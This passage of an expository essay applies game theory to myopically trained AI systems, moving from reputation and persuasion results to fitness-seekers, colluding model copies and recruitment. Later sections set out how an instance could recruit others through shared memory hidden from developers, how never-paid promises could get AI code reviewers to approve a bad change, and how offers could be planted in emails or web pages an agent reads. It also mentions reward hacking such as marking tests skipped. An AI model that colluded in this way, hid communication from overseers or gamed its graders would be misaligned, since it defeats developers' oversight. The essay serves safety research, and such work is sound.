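which means δ is at least about 0.77. A record of honesty can therefore replace commitment to full disclosure.

It can't replace commitment to the design that gets 60 convictions, however patient he is. Let v be his highest equilibrium payoff when judges know his motives. The argument is close to the one that held the restaurant to 2:

1. There are more innocent defendants than guilty ones, so the judge can't be willing to convict after every report he might make about an innocent person. Some report that he makes about innocent people must lead to acquittal.
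2. He has to be willing to make that report, which earns him 0 today and a future worth at most v.
3. With a guilty defendant he earns at most 1 today, and again a future worth at most v.

Since 30% of defendants are guilty, v ≤ 0.3(1 − δ) + δv, which simplifies to v ≤ 0.3. The prosecutor would need to flag exactly three in seven innocent people. Later judges can't tell whether a false flag followed that rule or broke it.

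Best and Quigley examine this problem in *Persuasion for the Long Run* (2024). One of their remedies is to let later receivers check the sender's randomness, just as the restaurant's customers could inspect its coin. The prosecutor would toss a weighted coin that today's judge can't see but later judges can, and flag an innocent defendant only if it came up heads. If his discount factor δ is at least 0.625, he can get the full 60% conviction rate.

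Judges' doubt about the prosecutor's motives can also help him. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, ask whether reputation can replace a legal commitment for an institution that makes regular announcements. They point out that it can for a very patient institution, by Fudenberg and Levine's theorem on noisy reputations, provided the public thinks a wide enough range of committed types possible. Suppose judges give 1% probability to a type of prosecutor that always flags the guilty and flags one innocent person in five. This type gets 44 convictions per 100 cases. If the prosecutor imitates this type, the surprise calculation used for the restaurant implies that judges will distrust his flags in at most about 56 cases on average. At δ = 0.999 he is guaranteed about 0.41, more than the 0.3 he could get if judges knew his motives. At δ = 0.99 the early losses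 are too large for the guarantee to beat 0.3, and it falls to about 0.19.

A sender may also make promises about what it will do. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a patient player who privately learns its current circumstances, announces an action and then acts. An honest type always does what it announced, while an opportunistic type does as it pleases. The patient player can secure a high payoff if its short-run opponents are unsure which actions are currently open to it. Otherwise it may do badly. For example, if customers expect honest restaurants to promise nothing, they can take a promise of high effort as a sign of dishonesty, and keeping the promise won't help. Customers can't draw this conclusion if circumstances sometimes leave an honest restaurant with only one possible action, because it then has to announce that action.

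### Getting each user to explore for the next

A sender can also use the same methods to benefit its receivers. People who choose only once have little reason to try an option that looks slightly worse, even if the result would help everyone who chooses later. Kremer, Mansour and Perry, in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), study a planner who sees how earlier users fared and recommends an option to each new one.

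Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth 1, 5 or 9, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Each option's value is the same for all users. The first user takes A, because its average of 5 is better than B's 4. If the planner published her result, the second user would try B only if A had turned out to be worth 1. If A were worth 5, everyone would keep choosing A and never discover whether B was worth 8.

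The planner can instead recommend B to the second user whenever A was worth 1 or 5, without saying which. A is then worth 3 on average, so she follows the advice.

| | Second user's average | Each later user's average |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reveals nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Planner publishes every result | 6 | 6.17 |
| Planner only recommends | 5.67 | 6.67 |

The second user does a little worse than if she had seen everything, but better than if she had known nothing. Kremer and colleagues find that the planner's best policy uses thresholds of this kind: the better the result from A, the later the user who explores B.

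Che and Hörner's *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (2018) applies the idea to a platform that recommends a new product. The platform sometimes recommends it without having any good news about it, which they call spamming. Users still follow its recommendations because some rest on real news. Suppose 40% of new products are good and a user tries one only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the platform has identified 10% of the good products, it can recommend up to about 17% of the rest and still be believed. Once it has identified 25% of them, it can recommend up to a third. In line with this, under Che and Hörner's best policy the platform spams very little just after a product's release, gradually spams more, and stops once it becomes too pessimistic about the product.

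The method is the same when the platform has other aims. In *Engagement Maximization* (2022), a platform chooses information to hold a user's attention, and its best policy minimises the user's welfare. This holds whether or not the platform can commit to its design.

### Receivers that learn instead of reasoning

A judge who keeps a running total of how convictions and acquittals have turned out after each kind of report doesn't need to know how the investigation was designed, so the prosecutor doesn't need to commit to a design.

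Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and the judge follows a mean-based rule like those in the previous section. The prosecutor reports honestly for the first 571. He flags about 171 guilty people, which gives convicting after a flag a lead of about 171 over acquitting. He then flags everyone. The lead now shrinks by 0.4 per case on average, because 70% of defendants are innocent, so it lasts for almost all of the remaining 429 cases. He gets about 171 + 429 = 600 convictions, and about 700 verdicts are just. The best committed design gives the same figures.

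Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, give general bounds. Let U be the sender's payoff with commitment against a receiver who reasons perfectly, T the number of rounds, R the receiver's regret and S its swap regret, both calculated separately for each message. Then, for some constants c and d, the sender can be sure of

average payoff ≥ U − c√(R/T)

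and can't get more than

average payoff ≤ U + d(S/T)

So a sender facing a no-regret receiver gets its full persuasion payoff in the long run, even without commitment. As in the previous section, the sender can sometimes do much better against such a receiver, unless the receiver has low swap regret or, like the judge, has only two actions.

By contrast, *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that, under a mild condition, small mistakes by the receiver barely change the sender's best payoff. The sender can leave a margin for error, as the prosecutor does when he flags 29 innocent people instead of 30.

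Senders can learn too. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers receivers who have two actions and a source of information that the sender can't see. The sender tries different messages, watches how often receivers take each action in each state, infers what they know, and then settles on one design. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with the best design grows at most in proportion to T^¾, so its average loss per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^¼. At that rate, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, so a sender would need to be very long-lived, or deal with very many receivers, to get close to the best design.

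### Language models as senders and receivers

Researchers have begun to test language models in these games. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and varied the receiver. DeepSeek-R1 shifted the opinions of receivers of every size and design, though by very different amounts. Dynamic persuasion, which takes place over several rounds, worked better than a single message on every receiver, and the difference was largest for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Larger sender models disclosed information in ways closer to what the theory recommends.

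The receivers in that study did not update their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so some of the shift in opinion may come from their errors or from persuasive wording rather than from well-chosen evidence. The theoretical limit on what a sender can gain applies only to receivers who reason correctly.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested whether a receiver can resist the sender. A judge who could announce a 90% standard and keep to it would get a better investigation, so persuasion between two parties that can both commit resembles a negotiation. The study first screened five language models on 62 settings with known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to the theory to be used in the rest of the study. In longer persuasion games, both behaved as they did in comparable bargaining games. The study concludes that the sender's advantage comes from making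 the first proposal as well as from knowing more. This result describes only models chosen for their agreement with theory.

Prompts can also determine much of the receiver's behavior. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), one prompt tells the receiving model that it is rational, updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A model that follows this prompt will behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver, but its behavior is little evidence of how it would treat a persuasive message in ordinary use.

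*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without commitment. In one version, the persuader states the possible disclosure rules in the conversation and takes the listener through the Bayesian calculation to get them to accept a proposal. The calculation may be correct for the stated rule, but nothing in a single conversation makes the persuader follow that rule. A listener who can't check the persuader's earlier claims is in the same position as a judge whose prosecutor investigates in private.

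## Whether a myopically trained AI system is a short-run player

The theorems about patient players rely on five assumptions about their short-run opponents. An AI system trained on near-term reward might meet all five or only some of them.

| Assumption about the short-run player | How far such an AI system meets it |
|---|---|
| It best-responds to its beliefs | Roughly, if it aims for a high score, but not if it follows learned rules |
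| It sees earlier rounds | Only what its prompt, notes or training data contain |
| A new player replaces it each round | Each conversation starts fresh, but the same model takes part in all of them |
| Its payoffs stay the same | Further training can change them, and so might a user who describes a new scoring rule |
| It gives later rounds no weight | Possibly, but training for it does not ensure it |

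Some evidence on best responses comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite preferences of its grader, the program that scores its answers. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from late in reinforcement learning followed the grader's supposed preference more than early versions did, even when this went against the wishes of users or developers. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for a later purpose, such as avoiding modification. The second kind of model gives the future some weight.

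Other systems earn high reward by habit. A model may learn to mark difficult software tests as skipped without reasoning about its grader. In a new situation, that habit may be far from a best response.

An AI system's payoffs are also less fixed than a diner's tastes. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving models a drive to score well on the current task in the way the user describes. Whoever writes that description could make an action the system's best response by saying that it scores well, without needing a reputation.

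### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training rewards a system only for near-term results, while myopic cognition means the system makes decisions without weighing later consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* separates the two because training controls the reward a system receives but not its internal goals. A high score in training could come from a system that aims for immediate reward or from one that aims to have its developers keep using it next year.

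Even the training can be less myopic than it looks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. The agent's reward depends on its current action and its action in the previous round.

| | Cheats now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheated last round** | −½ | −1 |
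| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cheating raises an agent's reward by ½ now and lowers it by 1 in the next round, so the agent does better to cooperate if its discount factor is above ½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which should produce an agent that always cheats. When trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that strengthens actions according to the reward that follows them, the agent cheated almost every time.

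They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the learning settings. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

Cheating earns a higher reward in any given round, but a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45, because each inherits the results of its own past behaviour. Selecting between learners therefore favours cooperation, although each learner's own training favours cheating. Selection favoured cooperation even when it took place after every round, so the effect did not depend on selection adding up rewards over a longer period.

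Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it mostly experienced cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and cheating after cheating, which earned −½. Its estimates therefore gave too little weight to comparing the two actions after the same previous action, which is the comparison that favors cheating.

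Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose users become more interested in the topics they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users who stayed. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%.

Rotating learners through separate copies of the environment removes most of the incentive to invest, because another learner collects the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the baseline in the simple tests, except in some small populations, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

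Developers also select between learners when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best over a longer trial. They choose among far fewer candidates, so the effect may be weak. But setting the discount factor to 0 in the training code doesn't guarantee that the model will act as a short-run player.

### Fitness-seekers and the length of an episode

If a system does aim at its training score, how far ahead it looks depends on exactly what it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that want to do well by whatever training or deployment selects for, rather than to reach a distant goal. A schemer wants to be selected only as a means to a long-term goal.

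| System | What it wants | How much of the future it weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward on the episode | High reward for the current episode | Everything up to the end of the episode |
| Seeks return on the action | Strong reinforcement of its current action | Later rewards that training credits to that action |
| Seeks influence in deployment | To be the system doing the work after release | The current selection step, or the whole deployment |
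| Schemer | A long-term goal that selection would serve | Possibly decades |

An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, and it may not match a single transcript. If developers score an agent for its work and then separately for admitting its mistakes, one transcript contains two episodes. If one score covers an agent's combined work across several transcripts, those transcripts form a single episode.

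Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, so a system that seeks return on the action behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two differ when separate actions earn separate rewards, as they can under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

Episode length determines whether a myopically trained system presses the button that adds 1 to its reward now and subtracts 10 in the next round. A system that maximises its reward on the episode, taking its choices in other episodes as given, presses the button only if the episode ends before the next round.

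| Rounds in each episode | When the system presses | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every round | −890 |
| 10 | Every tenth round | −80 |
| 100 | Round 100 only | 1 |

The system with long episodes is patient within each episode and short-sighted only at the end, when the penalty would fall in the next episode. A patient opponent therefore has far fewer opportunities to exploit it.

Longer episodes can also undo the reputation guarantee. Suppose a system buys ten dinners in a row and receives one reward for all ten. The restaurant has always made high effort. Like the regular customer, the system suspects that its first premium order will end the high effort for its remaining dinners, and it thinks the chance of this is 60%.

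If the system buys premium on the first night, it gets 3. On the second night it does best to buy basic, which is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and the restaurant's effort that night shows which kind it is. The other eight nights are worth 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 8 = 14.4 on average, so the total is 18.8. If the system buys basic for nine nights and premium on the tenth, it gets 21 for certain. So it waits until the tenth night to buy premium. Nobody sees what the restaurant does after an early premium purchase, so the next guest is just as suspicious. However patient the restaurant is, it sells only one premium dinner in ten. A system rewarded for each dinner separately would buy premium on the first night, because both kinds of restaurant work hard that night.

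A system that seeks influence in deployment isn't a short-run player, because it would turn down a high reward today if taking that reward might lead developers to withdraw it.

After release, there is often no reward to seek, and Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would then do. It may act as though it were still in training, or its other motives may take over. If it treated its whole deployment as one episode, it would behave like a long-run player, regardless of how long its training episodes were.

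### A chat model without memory

A chat model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next is a new player each time. But it can't see the record of earlier play, so a long-run player can't build a reputation with it.

Suppose such a model buys from the restaurant once a day, thinks 1% of restaurants always work hard and expects the others to make low effort. Because it forgets what the restaurant did before, it buys basic every day, even after ten years of hard work. The restaurant earns 1 at best, and the model never gets the benefits of a good restaurant. Forgetting also protects the model from threats when it is a rival deciding whether to enter a store's market. A weak store gains nothing by fighting a rival if later rivals will never hear of it, so it accepts entry, and each rival can enter and expect 0.49.

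A record can still reach the model through its training data, a web search or text that the other party pastes in. The other party can leave out unfavorable parts of the record, as Pei's sellers do when they erase reviews.

The model sees the earlier turns of its current conversation. If training rewarded each reply separately, each reply may act as a new short-run player with a complete record of those turns. Suppose a user and the model play the product-choice game over 50 turns, with the user as the firm, and the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the user always making high effort. A user who always makes high effort loses at most six premium sales, and so averages at least 88/50 = 1.76 a turn. Low effort with basic sales throughout would earn 1 a turn.

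A patient party can also try a thousand versions of an offer on a model that forgets each attempt, and then use whichever worked best. The reputation theorems don't cover this, because in them the short-run side is the one that learns from experience.

### An agent with persistent notes

An agent that keeps notes between tasks is much closer to the short-run players in the theorems. Each task has a new decision-maker who can read what happened in earlier ones, so a supplier or a customer can build a reputation with the agent.

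The theorems assume, though, that the record exists without any player having to produce it. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to write accurate notes for the next one, just as a motorist has no reason to hire a mechanic she distrusts for the benefit of later motorists. Developers would have to reward accurate notes as part of the current task.

Notes can also change the agent's goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one instance of a model might come to pursue a long-term goal, either by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. That instance would have a reason to pass the goal on through memory files or shared context. An instance that pursues only its current reward has little reason to spread that aim, so the long-term goal might prevail.

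That would gradually turn a series of short-run players into a long-run player. The argument is speculative. The nearest example is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, but what spread in that case was a character trait rather than a plan.

### Systems that follow fixed rules

Some systems may not compare payoffs. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that an agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button", and that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. So a supplier or developer can't predict what a system will do from knowing only that it is myopic.

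The company could replace the purchasing system whose reward depends on its discounts with one that declines any contract longer than a year. The new system would turn down the big discount that would cost the company 3 and accept ordinary quotes worth 1. A supplier couldn't influence its choice by building a good record, because that choice doesn't depend on what the system expects the supplier to do.

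Here the system is the commitment type, and the supplier best-responds to it. Whether that helps the company depends on the rule the system follows. A system that always took the largest discount would accept the long contract every time, and a supplier who discovered the rule could exploit it against every copy of the system.

### Copies that might keep a deal

Copies of one model also tend to reason in similar ways, unlike separate customers. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a deal between the agents that face the button in successive episodes, in which each refrains from pressing if and only if the agent before it refrained. An agent whose predecessor keeps the deal gives up 1 by refraining and avoids a penalty of 10, for a net gain of 9.

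The copies don't need to communicate, because an agent that expects the previous copy to reason exactly as it does can treat its own decision to refrain as evidence that the previous copy refrained. Even an agent that gives the future no weight might accept this argument, because the gain of 9 arrives in its own episode. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will press, since the previous copy has already decided.

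The usual reply is that reinforcement learning on single actions rewards breaking the deal:

| | Reward for pressing | Reward for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Previous copy pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Previous copy refrained | 1 | 0 |

Pressing earns 1 more in both rows, so each update that compares actions taken after the same history makes pressing more common. A model that never presses earns far more overall than one that always presses, but these updates don't compare whole models. Population-based training does compare whole models, so it could favour one that keeps the deal.

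*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes a similar distinction. Training that credits an action only with later rewards favours agents that judge each action separately, while training that also credits it with earlier rewards from the same episode favours agents that judge their policy as a whole.

Bell and colleagues have a related result from 2021 about environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it, agents that learn the value of each action can't settle on a non-ratifiable policy, which is roughly one that stops looking best once the agent follows it. Never pressing is non-ratifiable, because an agent that never presses would gain 1 by pressing once.

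The reply works only if training includes situations in which one episode affects another, since otherwise no update is relevant to the question. Redwood Research also considers it fragile when actions could collude to seize control of their own rewards. In theory, the actions that end up in control have no reason to repay those that helped, but repayment would by then require so little sacrifice that even a slight regard for the other actions could be enough.

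Copies that can keep a deal might also be harder to exploit. In the earlier example, an investor has 20 AI systems that each decide whether to open a shop in one town. If they choose separately, the first 14 stay out, and the investor earns at most 3. If the store instead knows that the systems are correlated copies that will all enter whatever it does, a weak store cannot deter any of them, so it accepts them all. Each system's expected profit is then 0.49, which gives the investor 9.8, as much as if she had bound herself to open everywhere. Training each system on its own town's profit could undo this arrangement, because a system that enters while the store can still deter others meets a price war and loses ½.

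Sharing weights doesn't make copies allies in every situation. When one copy monitors another, Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking monitor to report misbehaviour, because hiding it would gain the monitor nothing and risk a low reward.

### When the user is the short-run player

The roles can also be reversed. A company that offers a chat model deals with millions of people, many of whom have a single question or are individually unable to influence its policies. They are like the diners and the subscribers in a crowd, and the company is like the restaurant.

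The patient player is usually the company, not the model. A model that optimizes only its current answer does nothing to protect next year's subscriptions. But the company chooses how to train the model, and so how it behaves in millions of later conversations. A model with fixed weights also resembles the imaginary machine that forces the restaurant to make high effort, except that users can't easily check whether the company has replaced the model with a cheaper one.

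Suppose the company answers 51% of requests with an expensive model and the rest with a cheap one, and users can't tell in advance which they will get. With the restaurant's payoffs, the company earns 2.49 per request and users get 1.53 instead of 3. The bound on lost sales for this kind of reputation was about 23,000. A restaurant with one customer a day would take 63 years to reach that number, while a company with a million requests a day would take about half an hour. But users rarely see one another's conversations, so in practice the company's reputation can grow only as fast as reviews and published tests appear.

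New versions of the model make users unsure again about what they are dealing with, as a new owner does at a restaurant, and this could keep the reputation from wearing out. But if the company remembers individual users, they have a reason to think ahead and are no longer short-run players.

A developer can also be the patient player when it deals with its own AI systems. Redwood Research suggests that developers should always describe the scoring truthfully, at least in a trusted part of the prompt, so that their models learn to rely on the description. If a developer lied to one instance, later instances could learn of it through shared context and stop trusting the developer.

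### Which results carry over

| Result | Where it applies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a patient player's payoff when everyone knows its motives | Systems that best-respond within one-round episodes | Fixed rules, long episodes and systems that seek influence in deployment |
| A reputation secures nearly the commitment payoff | Agents with reliable notes, replies within one conversation, and users who can see a company's record | Chat models across conversations, fixed rules, and some systems with long episodes |
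| A patient player can steer a no-regret learner | Systems that keep learning, with low regret, from what the other party makes them earn | Models with fixed weights and no notes |
| Limits on persuasion by a sender with a known design | Receivers that know the design and reason correctly | Receivers that misjudge evidence or can't check the design |

The reputation guarantee also requires the system to think a committed opponent is possible and to update its beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Developers do not train systems specifically to start with, say, a 1% belief that a restaurant is committed. If the system gives that possibility zero probability, the patient player has no guarantee, even if the system has a perfect set of notes.

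A model with fixed weights can still behave like a learner if its notes list what each supplier's offers have earned and the model favours the supplier with the best total. A supplier could then build up a lead with good offers and use it up with bad ones, as the restaurant did with its regular customer. Deleting the notes would prevent this, but it would also erase the record of suppliers who had earned their lead honestly.

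## Recruiting myopic AI systems into long-term plans

A supplier that builds a better record than its rivals in an agent's notes has to make good offers for a while before it can profit from bad ones. A party with a long-term plan might skip that stage and recruit the system, which here means making an offer under which the needed action is the system's best choice today. Economists have shown that such an offer can cost almost nothing in some cases, even when the people who accept it look ahead and lose heavily by accepting.

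### Promises that never fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider who wants to influence a game and can do so only by promising payments that depend on what the players choose. The outsider can't change the rules, fine the players or remove any of their options. In the paper's example, two users each pick a fast or a slow service provider, and a provider works at half speed if both pick it.

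| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants them to pick different providers. It promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow. Fast is now better for user 1 whatever user 2 does (13 instead of 4, or 6 instead of 2). Slow is better for user 2 whatever user 1 does (4 instead of 3, or 12 instead of 6). So user 1 picks fast, user 2 picks slow, and the outsider owes them nothing.

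Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of steering players to a chosen outcome z is

price = sum over players i of max over xᵢ of [ uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z) ]

The bracket is what player i would gain by switching to xᵢ while the others keep to z. Promised payments for other outcomes cost nothing because those outcomes never happen, so the price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a tourist board wanted the restaurant to make high effort and its customer to buy premium. The restaurant would gain 1 by switching to low effort and the customer would gain nothing by switching to basic, so the board would have to pay 1 a day. It would also promise to compensate the customer if the restaurant made low effort, but it would never have to pay that compensation.

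An outsider who would accept any of several outcomes can name a set of actions for each player. *Game Implementation* (2022) shows that the outsider pays nothing if no player gains by leaving its own set while the others stay in theirs.

These results assume only one thing about how the players choose, which is that they avoid an action if another is never worse and sometimes better. The stronger assumptions are that the outsider can see what the players chose and that the players trust the outsider.

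### Customers who sign away competition

A group can agree to something that is bad for all its members, even when whoever proposes it pays them nothing. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist that asks its 100 customers to sign a promise not to buy from anyone else. A rival needs 15 customers to be viable, so the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival to appear, so she loses nothing by signing too.

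Earlier scholars had argued that such contracts could never be profitable. Suppose monopoly prices cost each customer 14 and earn the monopolist 10 from each. If one unsigned customer were enough to bring in a rival, every customer would demand at least 14 to sign, and the monopolist would refuse.

Now suppose the monopolist needs 90 signatures. Paying 14 for each would cost 1,260, and keeping the rival out is worth only 1,000. But Rasmusen and colleagues show that if it approaches the customers one at a time, it can buy 70 signatures for 980 and get the rest for nothing. With 70 signed, it needs 20 of the remaining 30 customers. It would be willing to pay 280 for those 20, because exclusion would then earn it 300 from the 30. The next customers know this, so they know that refusing won't bring in the rival, and they sign for nothing.

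By the same reasoning, the monopolist pays nothing for the first 70 signatures. Its plan would still work after as many as nine refusals, so no customer can stop it by refusing.

Segal and Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000. They stressed that a monopolist able to offer different terms to different customers can get the signatures it needs even if they coordinate. If it needed only 60 signatures, for example, it could pay 60 customers 14 each, which would cost 840 and leave it 160. In a reply under the same title, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the corrections but maintained that such contracts normally cost too much to be worthwhile, though under limited conditions they can be both profitable and harmful.

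Landeo and Spier (2009), in a laboratory experiment also titled *Naked Exclusion*, found that letting buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers.

All of these customers care about next year's price. A customer who didn't care would sign for a penny, even if she were the only customer and her refusal would certainly bring in the rival.

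### Five votes for five pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sway a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from the others. Suppose five people vote on a measure that needs three votes to pass and would leave each of them worse off by 10. A buyer promises every voter 11 for a decisive yes vote and 0.01 for any other yes vote.

| Yes votes among the other four | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
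|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the measure fails either way) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 (the measure passes either way) | −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the buyer pays only 0.05 in total, while the voters lose 50. This happens even if the measure is worth only 1 to the buyer. Discussing the vote beforehand doesn't help, as Dal Bó explains in a 2004 version of the article, because each voter would gain by breaking an agreement to vote no.

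He offers this as one explanation for why some interest groups seem to get so much from legislators for so little. In American data he cites, the benefits were worth around 10,000 times what the groups spent, though those figures don't show that the spending produced the benefits. His mechanism also depends on conditions that real committees may not meet. If the buyer can reward only a person's own vote, or only the final result, it has to compensate a full majority. Under a unanimity rule, every yes vote is decisive, so the buyer has to compensate everyone.

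Now suppose the harm comes after the vote and the voters care only about today. Each voter then compares 0.01 for voting yes with 0 for voting no, whether or not the vote is decisive. The buyer no longer needs the promise of 11 and can pay each voter without knowing how the others voted.

| Who decides | Cost if voters weigh the harm | Cost if voters ignore later harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person | just over 10 | 0.01 |
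| Five people by majority, with a special reward for decisive votes | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |
| Five people by majority, with rewards only for a person's own vote | just over 30 | at most 0.05 |
| Five people, who must be unanimous | just over 50 | 0.05 |

Ordinary voters are cheap to buy only as a group, and only with the right kind of promise. Voters who ignore later harm are cheap to buy under every rule. Dal Bó shows that costless capture fails if the committee can first vote secretly on switching to unanimity, because ordinary voters would make the switch to protect themselves. Voters who ignore the harm would have no reason to. Only a penalty that comes with the vote itself raises the price for both kinds of voter. If voting yes brought an immediate embarrassment worth 2, the buyer would have to pay slightly more than 2 for each vote it needed.

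### The argument that fitness-seekers come cheap

Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers, AI systems that want only to score well or be selected, are safer and easier to recruit because their wants are modest. A system that wants only a high score has little reason to seize power, because its developers can give it one using almost no resources. But an adversary might also be able to recruit the system by promising it a reward for help against the developers, and would need almost no resources to keep the promise.

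The adversary could be a person or another instance of the same model. Redwood Research suggests that a single instance with an ambitious goal could offer rewards to many others that care only about their own scores, for example through a shared memory that developers can't easily read. Most of the instances would work toward the ambitious goal without ever adopting it. In the worst case, Redwood says, they could behave as adversarially as schemers.

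Redwood Research also thinks developers can take some comfort from fitness-seekers being selfish, since one instance has no reason to care whether another succeeds. The committee example makes this less comforting. Its members sold their votes for pennies because each considered only the effect of a single vote, and a shared goal would have let them refuse together.

Promises that never have to be kept could also work on AI systems. Suppose a company has five AI systems review each proposed change to its software, and scores each one 1 if its verdict matches the majority's and 0 otherwise. If all five expect approval, each does best to approve, and likewise for rejection. A recruiter who wants a bad change approved promises 2 points to any system that approves and is outvoted. Approving is now never worse than rejecting and often better, so all five approve, none is outvoted, and the recruiter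 never has to award the points.

Redwood Research calls its analysis inherently speculative. It suggests devoting about 5% of the effort that directly targets fitness-seeking to the danger of manipulation by adversaries, and about 30% to preventing fitness-seeking motives from arising in training.

### What the recruiter has to get right

The recruiter needs the reviewers to believe that it will pay them, and a patient recruiter could earn that trust by paying reliably. Dal Bó makes the same suggestion about a large corporation that deals with one legislature after another. Suppose a recruiter gains 5 from each job and pays 0.01 afterwards, and no system will work for it again if it ever fails to pay. Paying every time earns it 4.99 per job. Cheating earns it 5 once and nothing afterwards, which is a discounted average of 5(1 − δ) per job, so paying is better whenever δ is at least 0.002.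 If the payment were smaller, an even less patient recruiter would do better by paying.

This works only if later systems learn whether the recruiter paid earlier ones, and a chat model without memory would not learn this. The promise to the reviewers is also weak because it never falls due, so there is never a record of anyone keeping it. If the last job puts the recruiter in control, the recruiter no longer needs a good record.

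Redwood Research expects the promise to be credible anyway, provided the recruiter looks capable of winning, because rewarding its helpers would take so few of its resources. But the winner would still need a reason to keep its promise. The system may not need much confidence that it will, though. If helping lowers its score by 0.01 and the promised reward is 1, helping is worthwhile as long as the system thinks the chance of being rewarded is above 1%.

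Developers also have trouble getting models to believe their offers. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container, to see whether it awards itself the maximum reward. The model may well suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away, and it has at least as much reason to doubt a stranger's offer.

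The offer also has to reach the system, and the recruiter has to find out what the system did. Someone outside a company may be able to get a message into an email or web page that an agent reads, but often can't see how the agent acted on it. Another instance inside the company is better placed to do both. Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that some systems would help without receiving any message. Such a system might reason that whoever ends up in power will reward the AI systems that helped, and so act now to please the likely winner.

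Finally, the offer has to be something the system values. A system that pursues reward doesn't value money, and the developers' computers assign the reward. An outsider could therefore offer only things the system treats as equivalent to reward, such as a user's approval or a passed test.

It is also unclear how much today's models want reward at all. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, includes the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. According to the list, the strongest argument that it does concerns models that please their overseers now in order to accomplish something later. A recruiter would have to offer such a model help with that later aim, not just a good score today.

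A recruiter can avoid all of these difficulties by making no promise and arranging matters so that the developers' own scoring rewards what it wants. For a system that considers only its current reward, Monderer and Tennenholtz's price formula reduces to

price = (highest reward available now) − (reward for the action the recruiter wants)

In the supplier example, the supplier didn't have to add any reward to get the purchasing system to cooperate, because the discount that tied the company to the supplier already earned the system the highest reward. The formula doesn't include the company's loss of 3. The system didn't have to trust the supplier, because the company itself provided the reward.

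This is the most plausible form of recruitment because it requires only a scoring rule that leaves out some later harm. However, the recruiter can get only actions that the rule already favours, or nearly favours, and it has to know enough about the rule to find them.

### Why recruitment might fail

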